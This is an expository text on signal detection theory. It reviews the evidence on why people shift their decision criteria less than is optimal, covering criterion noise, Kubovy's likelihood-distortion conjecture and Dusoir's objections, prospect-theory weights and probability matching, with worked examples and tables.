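Benjamin and colleagues have good reasons to think the criterion is somewhat noisy. People give longer runs of the same answer than chance would produce, and models that predict response times as well as answers need a starting point that varies between trials. People also have to remember where their criterion was, and could misremember it. But in a yes/no experiment, criterion noise and evidence noise have the same effect on the hit and false-alarm rates, so those rates alone can't separate them.

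To get around this, Benjamin and colleagues had 19 students study 210 words and then judge whether sets of one, two or four words were all old or all new. If people average the evidence over a set, the variance of the evidence should be a quarter as large for four words as for one. The criterion noise should stay the same, because the person still makes only one decision, so sensitivity should grow more slowly with set size than averaging alone would predict. A model with criterion noise best accounted for the responses of 16 of the 19 students.

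The averages suggest that the noise was modest. Sensitivity was 0.64 for single words and 1.10 for sets of four. Without criterion noise, averaging over four words would have raised it to 1.28. The difference implies a criterion variance σ² of about 0.13 when the evidence variance is 1, and with that much noise an ideal observer would appear to make 88% of the optimal shift. This is a crude estimate from group means, and the sets of two words imply a value only half as large. The students also used a six-point confidence scale, which requires five criteria instead of one. Benjamin and colleagues report that people discriminate less well with a four-point scale than with a yes/no answer, and even less well with an eight-point scale, so the noise in a yes/no task is probably smaller.

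Whether there is even this much noise is disputed. The model that did best in Benjamin and colleagues' comparison included noise and assumed that students kept the same criteria for every set size. When they let the criteria differ, the model without noise had a better average score than the one with noise (146 against 154; lower is better), although both did worse than the best model. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2012), in *On the measurement of criterion noise in Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed the data, ran a new experiment and questioned whether criterion noise contributes much to models of recognition memory. Benjamin (2013), in *Where is the criterion noise in recognition?*, challenged some of their conclusions and raised problems with the new experiment. Kellen, Klauer and Singmann (2013) replied in *On the Measurement of Criterion Noise in Signal Detection Theory*, revisiting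 their arguments.

Rosner and Kochanski (2009), in *The Law of Categorical Judgment (Corrected) and the Interpretation of Changes*, showed that the long-accepted equation for variable criteria can produce negative probabilities, and derived a replacement. The problem arises with rating scales, where several criteria have to stay in order, so it doesn't affect the algebra above, which has only one criterion.

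### Balakrishnan's missing errors

In 1998, Balakrishnan analysed vigilance tasks, in which people watch for occasional signals over a long period, and concluded that the criterion is never biased towards either answer, even when signals are rare.

Balakrishnan's argument relies on the answers that people give with least confidence. In the 25% task, the ideal observer says "no" to all evidence between 0 and 1.10, even though such evidence occurs on 42% of signal trials and only 25% of noise trials. If people adopt a strict criterion, their most hesitant "no" answers should likewise make up a larger share of signal trials than of noise trials. His measure, Ω, counts the "no" answers that fit this pattern and assumes no particular shape for the distributions. He found hardly any. He suggested that rare signals might instead change the relative spread of the evidence on signal and noise trials,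 or the rule people use to stop collecting it.

If β stays at 1 whatever the base rate, the partial shift that others have measured is an artefact and people don't adjust their criterion at all, which is worse than adjusting it too little.

Kornbrot's reply uses the line-length data, where Ω was also close to zero for all four observers. But observers A and D shifted clearly towards "long" on every other measure of bias, including a new area-based one that assumes no particular distribution. Kornbrot concludes that people do control their bias and that a measure that does not detect this is of little use.

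The reply shows that people's answers change, but Balakrishnan could accept that because he had other explanations for it. It doesn't explain why the hesitant errors are missing. With observer D's d′ of 2.49 and ln β of −1.08, normal theory predicts that about 8% of all answers in the biased condition should be hesitant errors, but Ω was 0.00. One possible reason is that confidence ratings are noisy. If people's boundaries between confidence levels vary, answers from either side of the neutral point get the same rating, which hides the expected pattern. Benjamin and colleagues credit Mueller and Weidemann (2008) with a model in which this kind of noise accounts for results that critics had cited against signal detection theory. Kornbrot's data also come from only four people and a different task, so Balakrishnan's vigilance results still lack a direct answer.

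### Tasks where the criterion is visible

Experiments avoid most of these problems when the researchers define the distributions themselves. In Healy and Kubovy's number task, for example, the shape of the distributions is known, and participants can read the numbers without perceptual error. Researchers can plot how often a person says "signal" at each value. The value at which the person says it half the time is the average criterion. The more the criterion varies, the flatter the curve, but its midpoint stays the same.

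Benjamin and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment by Kubovy, Rapoport and Tversky that kept other sources of variability to a minimum. Individual participants switched sharply from one answer to the other, as they would if their criterion were nearly fixed. Other studies found more gradual switching, especially when the two distributions were hard to tell apart, so external distributions don't guarantee a steady criterion.

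If wobble in the criterion is the only source of error, an ideal observer's apparent share of the optimal shift equals (estimated d′ / true d′)². In the number task, where true d′ was 1, the wobble could therefore explain a shortfall of at most 19% for a participant with an estimated d′ of 0.9. Participants who fell short in that task may have had mistaken beliefs about the distributions, but that would put the criterion in the wrong place rather than produce an artefact of measurement.

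A more direct method is to ask people to set the criterion explicitly. Norton and colleagues (2019), in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, had participants set it by rotating a line on a screen, and a model biased towards equal base rates described their behaviour well. With this method, researchers don't have to calculate the criterion from hit and false-alarm rates, and random variation in the settings averages out instead of biasing the result towards neutral.

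Some shortfalls are visible from earnings alone. The average observer in Layher and colleagues' hardest payoff condition would have earned more by always saying "new". That policy requires no criterion and no knowledge of the distributions, so neither heavy tails nor an unstable criterion justifies the lower earnings.

### How much of the shortfall is left

Logistic evidence would make an ideal observer's criterion shift appear to be about 81% of its true size. The criterion noise implied by the sets of four words would, on its own, make it appear to be 88%. A generous allowance for artefacts would combine the two, making the shift appear to be about 70% of its true size.

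That allowance could account for nearly all of the shortfall with likelihood cues in Zheng and colleagues' dot experiment, where people appeared to make about three quarters of the optimal shift. With reward cues, they appeared to make only about a third. The same allowance raises that to slightly under half, so more than half of the optimal shift is still missing.

The gap between reward cues and likelihood cues is especially hard to attribute to measurement, because the same people judged the same dots under both. Criterion noise could explain the gap only if their criteria had varied far more under reward cues. That would have lowered their estimated d′ under those cues, but d′ was higher under reward cues than under likelihood cues.

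## Misjudged probabilities, values and distributions

Measurement error can't account for the whole shortfall, especially for payoffs. One group of explanations proposes that people follow the ideal observer's rule but apply it to the wrong numbers. To set the best criterion, a person needs to know the base rate, the payoffs and the likelihood ratio at each level of evidence. Misjudging any of these can leave the criterion too close to neutral. But the errors affect responses to base rates and payoffs differently, so the usual finding that people respond less to payoffs than to base rates helps to distinguish between the explanations.

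### Curved utility

Someone who earns three points for recognising one stimulus and one point for recognising the other may not feel that the first answer is worth three times as much. Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts money into subjective value. A common form is

u(V) = V^α

When α is below 1, each extra point adds less value than the one before. In *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, Ackermann and Landy (2015) considered an α of 0.65 reasonable, given estimates from many studies. With that α, three points are worth 3^0.65 = 2.04 times as much as one. If errors earn nothing, a person who maximises utility will aim for a β of 2.04 instead of 3. Because α multiplies the logarithm of the payoff ratio, this person makes 65% of the optimal shift whatever that ratio is.

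People may feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If each error costs as much as the corresponding correct answer earns, this does not change the payoff ratio, because it multiplies both sides by the same factor.

Curved utility weakens the effect of payoffs but not of base rates, so it could help explain why people usually adjust less to payoffs than to base rates. It can't explain any shortfall with base rates. Explaining the dot experiment would also take more curvature than seems plausible. People made a third of the optimal shift there, so α would have to be about ⅓, and $8 would feel only twice as good as $1.

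Utility probably doesn't curve that much over a few points, either. In the dot experiment, points accumulated towards a single bonus. For someone who already has 500 points and applies V^0.65 to the total, three more points are worth 2.998 times as much as one more, so curvature matters only if people value each trial's payoff separately.

### Weighted probabilities

Prospect theory is a model of how people choose between gambles. It gives each probability a decision weight, which says how much the probability counts in the choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, trace the curvature of both the weighting function and the value function partly to diminishing sensitivity. Ackermann and Landy use this standard form of the weighting function:

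w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. At γ = 0.5, which Ackermann and Landy paired with an α of 0.65, a probability of 25% has a weight of 0.27 and a probability of 75% has a weight of 0.46. The denominator is the same for p and 1 − p, so it drops out of the odds:

w(p) / w(1 − p) = [p / (1 − p)]^γ

Odds of 3:1 therefore have the same effect as odds of √3:1, or about 1.73:1. If people weight the base rate this way, they set the same criterion as the halfway observer in the 25% task.

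Because a decision weight is not a belief, a person with these weights may know that the signal occurs on a quarter of the trials. Telling people the base rate would therefore not remove the shortfall.

With equal base rates, the weighted odds are 1 whatever γ is, so probability weighting has no effect on how people respond to payoffs. It predicts a shortfall with base rates only, which is the wrong way round. If people distort both inputs, the criterion they aim for is

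ln β = γ × ln[P(noise)/P(signal)] + α × ln(payoff ratio)

People will then respond more to base rates than to payoffs only if γ is larger than α. With the values that Ackermann and Landy considered typical, γ is smaller, and people would make 50% of the optimal shift for base rates and 65% for payoffs.

The weighting function describes choices between stated odds, but people who learn odds from experience often act as though rare events were rarer than they are. This would push the criterion past the optimum. It might be why Maddox and Bohil's well-practised observers over-adjusted, but it fits badly with the results of *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, whose participants also learned from experience and made less than a third of the optimal shift.

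### Kubovy's conjecture

In 1977, Michael Kubovy proposed that people choose the right β but set their criterion in the wrong place because they misjudge the distributions. *A reply to Dusoir* (Kubovy, 1978) explains this with an observer who learns the two distributions in training, when signal and noise are equally common, and underestimates their tails. Strong evidence for a signal lies in the upper tail of the noise distribution, so an observer who underestimates how often noise produces such evidence will take it to be more conclusive than it is. The observer will therefore overestimate likelihood ratios above 1 and, by the same reasoning, underestimate ratios below 1.

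Now suppose that signals become rare and the optimal β is 3. The observer works this out correctly and looks for the point where the likelihood ratio seems to be 3, but the true ratio there is lower. If the logarithm of the ratio always seems 1.5 times as large as it is, the true ln β is ln 3 / 1.5, or 0.73, so β is 2.08. In the 25% task, the observer places the criterion at 0.73 instead of 1.10.

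A plausible misconception is enough to cause under-adjustment. With normal distributions, an observer need only believe that each has a standard deviation of 0.82 when it is really 1. Believing that the means are 1.5 standard deviations apart when they are 1 apart has the same effect, so people who overestimate their own sensitivity can be expected to under-adjust.

Kubovy's evidence came from his 1971 dissertation, which was about social influence. Twelve participants did numerical versions of a detection task and then estimated the probability that a given observation came from one distribution rather than the other. They overestimated high probabilities and underestimated low ones, as the conjecture requires. (A person with the distortion above would judge a true probability of 75% to be 84%.)

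### Dusoir's objections

Dusoir (1978), in *Kubovy on "A possible basis for conservatism in signal detection and probabilistic categorization tasks"*, found a mistake in the original argument. Kubovy had written that when signals occur on 25% of trials, a likelihood ratio of 3 means a 75% probability of a signal. The correct probability is 50%, because the ratio only offsets the prior odds of 1 to 3. Kubovy accepted this. The same evidence would have meant a 75% probability in training, and the correction does not undermine the conjecture.

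The data were harder to reconcile with the idea that people misjudge the distributions. If they do, they should misjudge them in the same way whether base rates or payoffs give them a reason to shift, so equal values of optimal β should lead to equal criteria. Kubovy had noticed that they did not for an observer in Green and Swets's textbook, but he didn't know whether the base-rate and payoff data came from the same period. He had also swapped the labels on the two sets of data, as Dusoir pointed out. The observer actually fell further short of the optimal shift with base rates than with payoffs.

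Dusoir therefore turned to a 1967 experiment by Galanter and Holman, who had tested two observers under both conditions close together in time. He estimated the observers' criteria from the published graphs. The table gives his estimates as shares of the optimal distance in ln β between the two opposite criteria.

| What favoured one answer | Optimal β | Observer 1 | Observer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
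| Base rates | 7/3 or 3/7 | 52% | 46% |
| Base rates | 9 or 1/9 | 38% | 35% |
| Payoffs | 15 or 1/15 | 20% | 28% |
| Payoffs | 25 or 1/25 | 30% | 37% |

Observer 1's results are a problem for Kubovy's explanation. With base rates of nine to one, this observer's criteria were 1.68 apart in ln β. With payoffs of fifteen to one, they were only 1.06 apart, even though these payoffs called for a larger shift. A single distortion of the likelihood ratio can't produce this pattern, because a more extreme target should always lead to a more extreme criterion. Observer 2's criteria were nearly the same distance apart in the two conditions, at 1.54 and 1.51.

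Kubovy replied that, of the three observers, one showed a discrepancy in one direction, one in the other and one showed none. He also thought Dusoir's readings were too crude to rely on heavily. This defence was reasonable in 1978, but three years later he and Healy found that criteria were closer to the optimum for base rates than for payoffs, and Zheng and colleagues have since found a large gap in the same direction among hundreds of people.

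Dusoir also objected that if the likelihood ratio is distorted in a fixed way, β should not depend on how easy the signal is to detect, as long as the base rates and payoffs stay the same. Yet β and d′ had a correlation above 0.5 in six of the twelve sets of measurements that Dusoir had collected himself. Kubovy replied that every other explanation then on offer had the same difficulty, and that leaving this problem unsolved was no reason to reject an explanation that solved another.

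He was right that the difficulty is general. Curved utility, weighted probabilities and exaggerated likelihood ratios all imply that a person makes the same share of the optimal shift at every level of sensitivity. But in Layher and colleagues' payoff group, that share rose from 38% to 78% when the faces became easier to remember, because the optimal shift shrank while people kept almost the same criteria. None of the three distortions can explain this unless the distortion itself changes with sensitivity.

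### The planted estimates

Dusoir's last objection was to Kubovy's experiment. Because Kubovy's dissertation was about social influence, trials with feedback alternated with "influence" trials, on which participants saw an estimate that he had planted. He drew each estimate from the same distribution as the observation on that trial and kept it within a fixed distance of the right answer. Overestimates and underestimates were about equally common overall.

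Whether the planted estimate was more often too high or too low depended on the level of evidence. Dusoir calculated that when the true probability was 88%, the planted estimate was too low on 84% of trials under one version of the procedure and on 91% under the other. At low probabilities it was usually too high. Participants who noticed this and reacted against it would have made their own estimates more extreme, which is what Kubovy found.

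Kubovy accepted the mathematics but disputed the psychological explanation. When participants' answers to the same observation differed between influence and feedback trials, they had moved towards the planted estimate in 57% to 79% of cases (median 69%). He argued that people who conform on one trial are unlikely to rebel on the next. This makes Dusoir's explanation less plausible but doesn't quite exclude it, because a person could follow a cautious estimate on one trial and overcorrect on the next.

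Dusoir also raised a more general doubt that Kubovy's reply doesn't address. A researcher who infers people's internal likelihood ratios from the probabilities they state has to assume that people translate one into the other without distortion. If people overuse the ends of the scale, their estimates will look too extreme even when they understand the distributions well.

### Why Edwards's conservatism works the other way

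Kubovy's participants were too sure of what an observation meant, whereas much of the research on probability judgement in the 1960s had found people not sure enough. In a typical experiment, participants saw evidence about which of two hypotheses was true and revised their estimate as more came in. Edwards (1968) concluded from such experiments, in *Conservatism in human information processing*, that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as one should.

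Edwards's findings cannot explain under-adjustment, because undervaluing the evidence makes people over-adjust, as explained earlier. In the 25% task, Edwards's figures would put the criterion between 2.20 and 5.49. Kubovy's distortion instead pulls the criterion towards neutral.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Edwards attributed most of the effect to "misaggregation", meaning that people understand each piece of evidence correctly but combine the pieces badly. In a detection task, however, each trial has only one observation to combine with the base rate. Kubovy's participants also judged single observations.

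The rival explanation in Edwards's field was closer to Kubovy's. *Subjective Sampling Distributions and Conservatism* (1968) describes earlier research that attributed people's small revisions to inaccurate beliefs about the distributions, and reports an experiment that trained participants on what samples from two populations imply. But this explanation requires people to think that the two hypotheses produce more similar evidence than they do, which is the opposite of the mistake Kubovy's observer makes.

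### What each distortion predicts about the gap

In Kubovy's account, people distort the likelihood ratio before they combine it with the base rate. Dusoir worked out what would happen if people instead misjudged the posterior odds, which are the odds of a signal given both the base rate and the evidence. Kubovy dismissed this version as "an implausible straw man", but it makes an interesting prediction.

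With equal payoffs, a person should say "signal" when the odds of a signal pass 1 to 1. Exaggerating the odds doesn't move that point, because even odds still seem even, so the person adjusts fully to base rates. With payoffs of 3 to 1 against saying "signal", the person waits for odds that seem to be 3 to 1. If those odds seem more extreme than they are, the criterion shifts less than the payoffs warrant. Exaggerating the odds would therefore make people adjust less to payoffs than to base rates.

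Dusoir showed that exaggerated posterior odds can't fully explain why people shift their criteria too little. They can't account for either threshold used by Galanter and Holman's observer 1, who said "signal" once the probability of one reached about 21% when the base rate was 10%, but only once it reached about 80% when the base rate was 90%.

The table shows the β that a person would reach when the optimal β is 3. The last row shows the β values that correspond to the shares of the optimal shift observed in the dot experiment.

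| Distortion | β with base rates of 3:1 | β with payoffs of 3:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, α = 0.65 | 3 | 2.04 |
| Probability weighting, γ = 0.5 | 1.73 | 3 |
| Both of these | 1.73 | 2.04 |
| Log likelihood ratios × 1.5 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Log posterior odds × 1.5 | 3 | 2.08 |
| Log likelihood ratios × 1.5, with utility | 2.08 | 1.61 |
| Dot experiment, approximately | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The combination of curved utility and exaggerated likelihood ratios comes closest to matching the experiment, and would match it with an α of 0.44 and a factor of 1.33. But two adjustable parameters can fit almost any two results, so the combination would be convincing only if somebody measured people's distortions in a separate task and used those measurements to predict their criteria.

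### Ackermann and Landy's lotteries

Ackermann and Landy ran a test of this kind for utility and probability weighting. Participants first made 400 choices between two lotteries. One offered $50 with a probability p of 10%, 18%, 28% or 40%, and the other offered a smaller prize, V, with probability 1 − p. At the end, a computer played one of each participant's chosen lotteries and paid out the result, which gave participants a reason to choose the lottery they preferred.

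With an α of 0.65 and a γ of 0.5, a person should give up a 10% chance of $50 only for a 90% chance of at least $9.22. Someone who went by average winnings would accept $5.56. After each block of 100 choices, Ackermann and Landy re-estimated the participant's parameters and used them to pick the prizes for the next block, so that the choices stayed difficult. In pilot work, people had given extra weight to whichever prize kept changing, so the model also multiplies V by a factor δ. It predicts that a person will take the smaller prize when

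V > [p / (1 − p)]^(γ/α) × $50 / δ

Six participants did not continue. One had calculated the average winnings of every lottery, and five had used rules of thumb that the model couldn't describe, such as nearly always choosing the more likely prize.

The others went on to a visual task with two possible target locations. Ackermann and Landy had already found the contrasts at which a faint striped patch to the left or right of centre gave each person a d′ of 0.5 and 1. They then varied how likely the target was to appear at each location and how much a correct answer there would earn. They used each person's lottery parameters to calculate the subjective utility of every possible criterion, and took the one with the highest utility as that person's optimum.

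Even after Ackermann and Landy allowed for how each person weighted money and probability when choosing lotteries, people's criteria were not close to their personal optima. The researchers therefore could not describe them as choosing well from distorted values and probabilities. This evidence is stronger because the study excluded people whose lottery choices prospect theory could not describe.

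However, the personal optima may have been inaccurate, because α and γ appear in the rule for choosing between lotteries only as the ratio γ/α. A person with an α of 0.65 and a γ of 0.5 would make the same lottery choices as a person with an α of 0.91 and a γ of 0.7. Yet if the weights apply to base rates and payoffs as in the formula above, the first person should make 50% of the optimal shift for base rates and the second should make 70%.

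The task can measure whether γ is larger than α, and therefore whether a person should respond more to base rates or to payoffs. So lotteries are useful for testing whether distorted inputs explain the gap, although they predict the size of each shift poorly.

### The slope at the neutral criterion

Ackermann and Landy had more success with a different idea. They suppose that people start from the neutral criterion and move away from it according to how much they stand to gain by moving. The relevant quantity is the slope of the reward function at c = 0. If errors earn nothing, the slope there is

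φ(d′/2) × [P(noise) × V(correct rejection) − P(signal) × V(hit)]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. In the 25% task, with one point for each correct answer, this comes to 0.352 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 0.176 points per standard deviation. Moving the criterion a tenth of a standard deviation away from neutral would save about seven errors in 400 trials.

The slope of the reward function predicted people's criteria whether Ackermann and Landy calculated it from actual or subjective gains, and subjective gains gave better predictions overall. The two researchers therefore keep prospect theory's distorted probabilities and values but drop the assumption that people choose the best criterion given those distortions. In their account, people follow the slope at their starting point, and the reward function flattens as it approaches the optimum.

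This account has an advantage over all those based on distorted inputs alone, because it predicts that people who follow the slope will hardly change their criteria when the task becomes harder. Halving d′ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the optimal criterion in the 25% task, from 1.10 to 2.20, but raises the slope at neutral only from 0.176 to 0.193. Layher and colleagues' payoff group behaved this way. From their harder condition to their easier one, the slope falls by about 7%, and the distance between people's criteria fell by 2%.

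The slope does not explain why people respond less to payoffs than to base rates. In the dot experiment, the factor in square brackets is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the stated odds and 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 for rewards of three points on one side and one on the other. The slope was therefore twice as steep for rewards, yet people shifted about half as far. With subjective weights, using an α of 0.65 and a γ of 0.5, the slope for rewards is still 1.9 times as steep. If people judge a gain relative to what they already earn at neutral, the actual slopes are equal, which still would not explain the smaller shift for rewards. In *Optimal classifier feedback improves cost-benefit but not base-rate decision criterion learning*, Maddox and Bohil propose that the cause is a conflict between earning the most and being right, which arises only with unequal payoffs.

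In one experiment the order was reversed, and observers came closer to the optimum for payoffs than for base rates. In *Conservatism in a 2AFC Task*, Ackermann, Pomplun and Landy asked six observers which of two noisy patches contained a target. Observers lost 100 points for each error. In the payoff sessions, they earned 100 points for a correct answer on one side and between 40 and 250 for a correct answer on the other. In the base-rate sessions, the target was on the right on between 41% and 64% of trials. The optimal β covered nearly the same range in both sets of conditions, from about 1.4 down to about 0.57, and observers under-adjusted in both.

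The slope at neutral matches the direction of this result, since its range was about 14% wider across the payoff conditions than across the base-rate conditions. Prospect theory's weights match it only under some assumptions. With an α of 0.65 and a γ of 0.5, they predict 65% of the optimal shift for payoffs and 50% for base rates if losses count the same as gains. If losses count double, the predicted shift for payoffs drops to 44% of optimal, because the fixed 100-point penalty makes the differences between the rewards less important.

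## Probability matching

Explanations based on misjudged inputs assume that people choose a criterion based on what they expect it to earn, even if they are wrong. Probability matching does not require that assumption. People who match give each answer about as often as it is correct, so if signals occur on a quarter of the trials, they answer "yes" on about a quarter of them.

The idea of probability matching comes from experiments in which people predict which of two events will happen next. If one event happens at random 70% of the time, a person who always predicts it will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead predict it on only 70% of trials, which makes them right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

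In signal detection, "probability matching" refers to two different hypotheses. Thomas and Legge (1970), in *Probability matching as a basis for detection and recognition decisions*, proposed that people have a fixed criterion and place it where their overall rate of "yes" answers equals the base rate of signals. This hypothesis can be called "rate matching". In Lee's "micromatching" model, people judge on each trial how probable a signal is given the evidence and say "yes" with that probability, without using a criterion. For example, if the evidence makes a signal 30% likely, they say "yes" 30% of the time.

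### Rate matching in the 25% task

Signals divide into hits and misses, and "yes" answers divide into hits and false alarms. If there are as many "yes" answers as signals, there must also be as many false alarms as misses:

P(signal) × (1 − hit rate) = P(noise) × false-alarm rate

If signals occur on 25% of trials and d′ = 1, an observer who matches probabilities by saying "yes" on 25% of trials has a criterion of c = 0.48, a hit rate of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Over 400 trials, this observer makes about 49 misses and 49 false alarms. The ideal observer makes 73 misses and 16 or 17 false alarms, and says "yes" on only 11% of trials. The matcher's β is 1.61, while the ideal observer's is 3.

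The prediction changes with sensitivity. In every row of this table the matcher says "yes" on 25% of trials.

| d′ | "Yes" rate, ideal | c, ideal | c, matching | β, matching | Share of the optimal shift | Errors in 400 trials, ideal | Errors in 400 trials, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 2.20 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 26% | 100 | 125 |
| 1 | 11% | 1.10 | 0.48 | 1.61 | 44% | 89 | 98 |
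| 2 | 21% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 2.05 | 65% | 51 | 52 |

Matching adds almost no errors when the evidence is good, but when the evidence is poor, the matcher makes many more errors than the 100 made by someone who always says "no".

A rate matcher's criterion moves only a little as d′ changes, while the optimal shift shrinks as d′ rises. The matcher therefore makes a larger share of the optimal shift when the evidence is better. This is an advantage over explanations based on distorted inputs, which imply a constant share.

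The rule also requires little information, since people need to know only the base rate and roughly how often they have been saying "yes". Dusoir (1975), in *Treatments of bias in detection and recognition models*, reports that Thomas and Legge were partly motivated by doubts that people have the information to calculate β, especially if they are inexperienced and get no feedback.

People can keep their answers to a target rate when asked. In a 1961 experiment by Swets, Tanner and Birdsall, which Dusoir also describes, four experienced observers had to keep their false-alarm rate within set ranges, such as 21% to 28%. They learned their actual rate only at the end of each block. Averaged over 18 blocks, the largest deviation was four percentage points. But this shows only that people can aim at a rate, and the target was the false-alarm rate, not the overall rate of "yes" answers.

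### Do response rates match base rates?

Some of the early evidence for rate matching could hardly have contradicted it. Parks supported the rule in 1966 with data from a 1912 memory experiment on magazine advertisements, and Thomas and Legge used a 1959 experiment in which Swets tested three listeners at four levels of difficulty. Both experiments had a base rate of 50%, so a matcher would say "yes" half the time, but so would an ideal observer with equal payoffs or anyone who kept a neutral criterion.

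Experiments with unequal base rates are more informative, but Dusoir was not convinced that they support matching. In one, by Tanner, Swets and Green, two listeners tried to detect a sound that occurred on 10% to 90% of trials, depending on the condition. Payoffs were symmetric, and the listeners got feedback after every trial. Thomas and Legge thought that both listeners matched. But one was erratic, with hit rates that differed by 0.2 between two conditions with the same base rate. The other favoured the more common answer more strongly than matching predicts at seven of the eight data points.

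Creelman and Donaldson (1968) had two people judge line lengths at 11 base rates between 5% and 95%. Both deviated systematically from matching when the task was hard and the stakes were low. When the stakes were ten times as high, one of them at every base rate gave one answer less often than it was correct.

Parks found that probability matching fit the data from two memory experiments with unequal base rates satisfactorily, but he looked only at group data. A group can match on average even if none of its members does, for example if some people keep a nearly neutral criterion while others nearly always give the answer that is more often correct.

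Rate matching applies, at best, when people know the base rate or can learn it. It always predicts that people will say "yes" more often as signals become more common. But Dusoir cites several experiments in which people could say "yes" either more or less often, depending on the feedback and on what they had been told.

The experiments described earlier allow a further check, because the base rate and average d′ determine where a rate matcher would put the criterion. The table shows the magnitude of c, averaged over the two directions of bias except in the height task.

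| Experiment | d′ | c, optimal | c, matching | c, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and Kubovy, heights | 1.18 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Layher and colleagues, faces shown once | 0.27 | 4.07 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Layher and colleagues, faces shown five times | 0.85 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Kantner and colleagues, no feedback | 0.13 | 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Kantner and colleagues, feedback | 0.13 | 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
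| Zheng and colleagues, cue before the dots | 1.42 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Zheng and colleagues, cue after the dots | 1.18 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

When the evidence is very weak, matching predicts people's criteria much more closely than the optimum does. It almost exactly predicts the criterion for faces shown once. But matching also predicts that the criteria would move inward when the faces became easier to remember, and they moved slightly outward.

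The height task supports probability matching less well than it appears to. The figures are from Healy and Kubovy's 1977 experiment, in which a message before each block gave the exact numbers of men and women, which participants had to repeat correctly before starting. This should have made matching easy. With 10 men and 30 women, the mean β was 1.65, close to the 1.71 that matching predicts. But with 20 of each it was 1.26 rather than 1, so participants were already reluctant to say "man". On the log scale, β changed between the two conditions by only about half what matching predicts.

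Kantner and colleagues' students shifted their criteria less than matching predicts without feedback and more than it predicts with feedback. Zheng and colleagues' participants also shifted more than matching predicts. The table bases that prediction on the stated odds of three to one, but the true odds were lower, and matching to those would have put the criteria even closer to neutral. Maddox and Bohil's results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a rate matcher always stops short of the optimum and many of their practised observers went past it.

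### What to do about payoffs

Rate matching by itself does not depend on payoffs. If signals occur on half the trials, a matcher says "yes" on half the trials, whether a miss costs one cent or a hundred. It therefore cannot explain why unequal payoffs alone shifted people's criteria in Healy and Kubovy's 1981 experiment.

Thomas and Legge therefore added a multiplier, k:

P("yes") = k × P(signal)

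For tasks in which each error costs as much as the corresponding correct answer earns, they proposed

k = 2 × V(hit) / [V(hit) + V(correct rejection)]

With equal payoffs, k is 1 and the rule reduces to ordinary matching. If signals occur on half the trials and a hit earns 15 times as much as a correct rejection, k is 1.875 and the person should say "yes" on 94% of trials.

This rule fitted one observer in Green and Swets's textbook, who worked under five sets of payoffs. Dusoir points out that it failed badly on Galanter and Holman's fuller data. Where the rule predicted 94% "yes" answers, one of their observers gave fewer than 75% and another fewer than 80%. With the payoffs reversed, the rule predicted 6%, and the same two observers gave more than 20% and more than 25%. Two other observers missed by even more. Every deviation was towards neutral, even though Dusoir read the published graphs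 in the rule's favour wherever they were unclear.

The extended rule also predicts that people will respond more to payoffs than to base rates, the reverse of the usual finding. Suppose d′ is 1, signals occur on half the trials and a correct rejection is worth three times as much as a hit. Then k is 0.5, so the rule predicts that the person will say "yes" on 25% of trials. That rate requires a criterion of 0.76 and a β of 2.14. If payoffs are equal and noise is three times as common as signals, the predicted β is only 1.61.

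If signals occur on 75% of trials and a hit is worth three times as much as a correct rejection, the rule gives a "yes" rate of 112.5%, which is impossible.

### Answering at random in proportion to the odds

Micromatching produces very different choices from a fixed criterion. In the 25% task with d′ = 1, the probability that a micromatcher says "yes" to evidence x is

P("yes" given x) = 1 / (1 + 3e^(−x))

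This comes to 10% at x = −1.10, 25% at 0, 50% at 1.10 and 75% at 2.20. A graph of the choices against x is a gentle S-shaped curve, while a rate matcher's graph is a step at x = 0.48, where the answer changes from always "no" to always "yes".

A match between the overall "yes" rate and the base rate is no evidence for one kind of matcher over the other. A micromatcher's "yes" rate is the average probability of a signal over all trials, which is the base rate, so both kinds say "yes" on 25% of trials.

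Hit and false-alarm rates also can't reliably distinguish micromatching from rate matching. A micromatcher with a true d′ of 1 has a hit rate of about 38% and a false-alarm rate of about 21%. The standard formulas convert these rates to a d′ of 0.51, a c of 0.56 and a β of 1.33, almost the same values as for a rate matcher with a true d′ of 0.5. Micromatching can therefore look like under-adjustment in an ordinary yes/no experiment.

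When the experimenter can see the evidence, micromatching produces an S-shaped curve that crosses 50% at 1.10, the optimal criterion. So micromatching cannot explain why the midpoints of people's curves fall short of the optimum in number tasks, or why people who set a criterion by hand, as in Norton and colleagues' study, also keep it too close to neutral.

Kubovy, Rapoport and Tversky tested micromatching in 1971 with a detection task that had no sensory component. Participants could perceive the evidence without error, so random variation in perception could not hide the abrupt change in responses that a fixed cutoff would produce. Kubovy and his colleagues found that a fixed cutoff described the choices well, and they rejected a generalised version of Lee's model.

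Healy and Kubovy's height task supports the same conclusion. Someone who used the numbers perfectly would have had a d′ of about 1.42. When men and women were equally common, a micromatcher would have had an apparent d′ of about 0.91, because answering at random wastes information. The participants' average was 1.32.

In tasks where people switch more gradually between answers, the cause could be random answering, noisy perception, or a criterion that varies from trial to trial. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, separated these possibilities by showing people the same trials twice. Someone who answers at random in proportion to the odds will often contradict themselves when the odds are close to even. Without perceptual noise, the chance that their two answers agree equals the chance that one answer is correct, because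 the correct answer and both of their answers are drawn from the same odds. Someone who is correct 60% of the time would therefore give the same answer both times on only 60% of trials.

A person with a fixed criterion and noisy perception also gives different answers to the same stimulus, so inconsistency alone doesn't show that someone is answering at random. But as the signal gets weaker, the internal noise that a researcher infers from the answers stays the same if the person has a fixed criterion, and appears to become very large if they answer at random.

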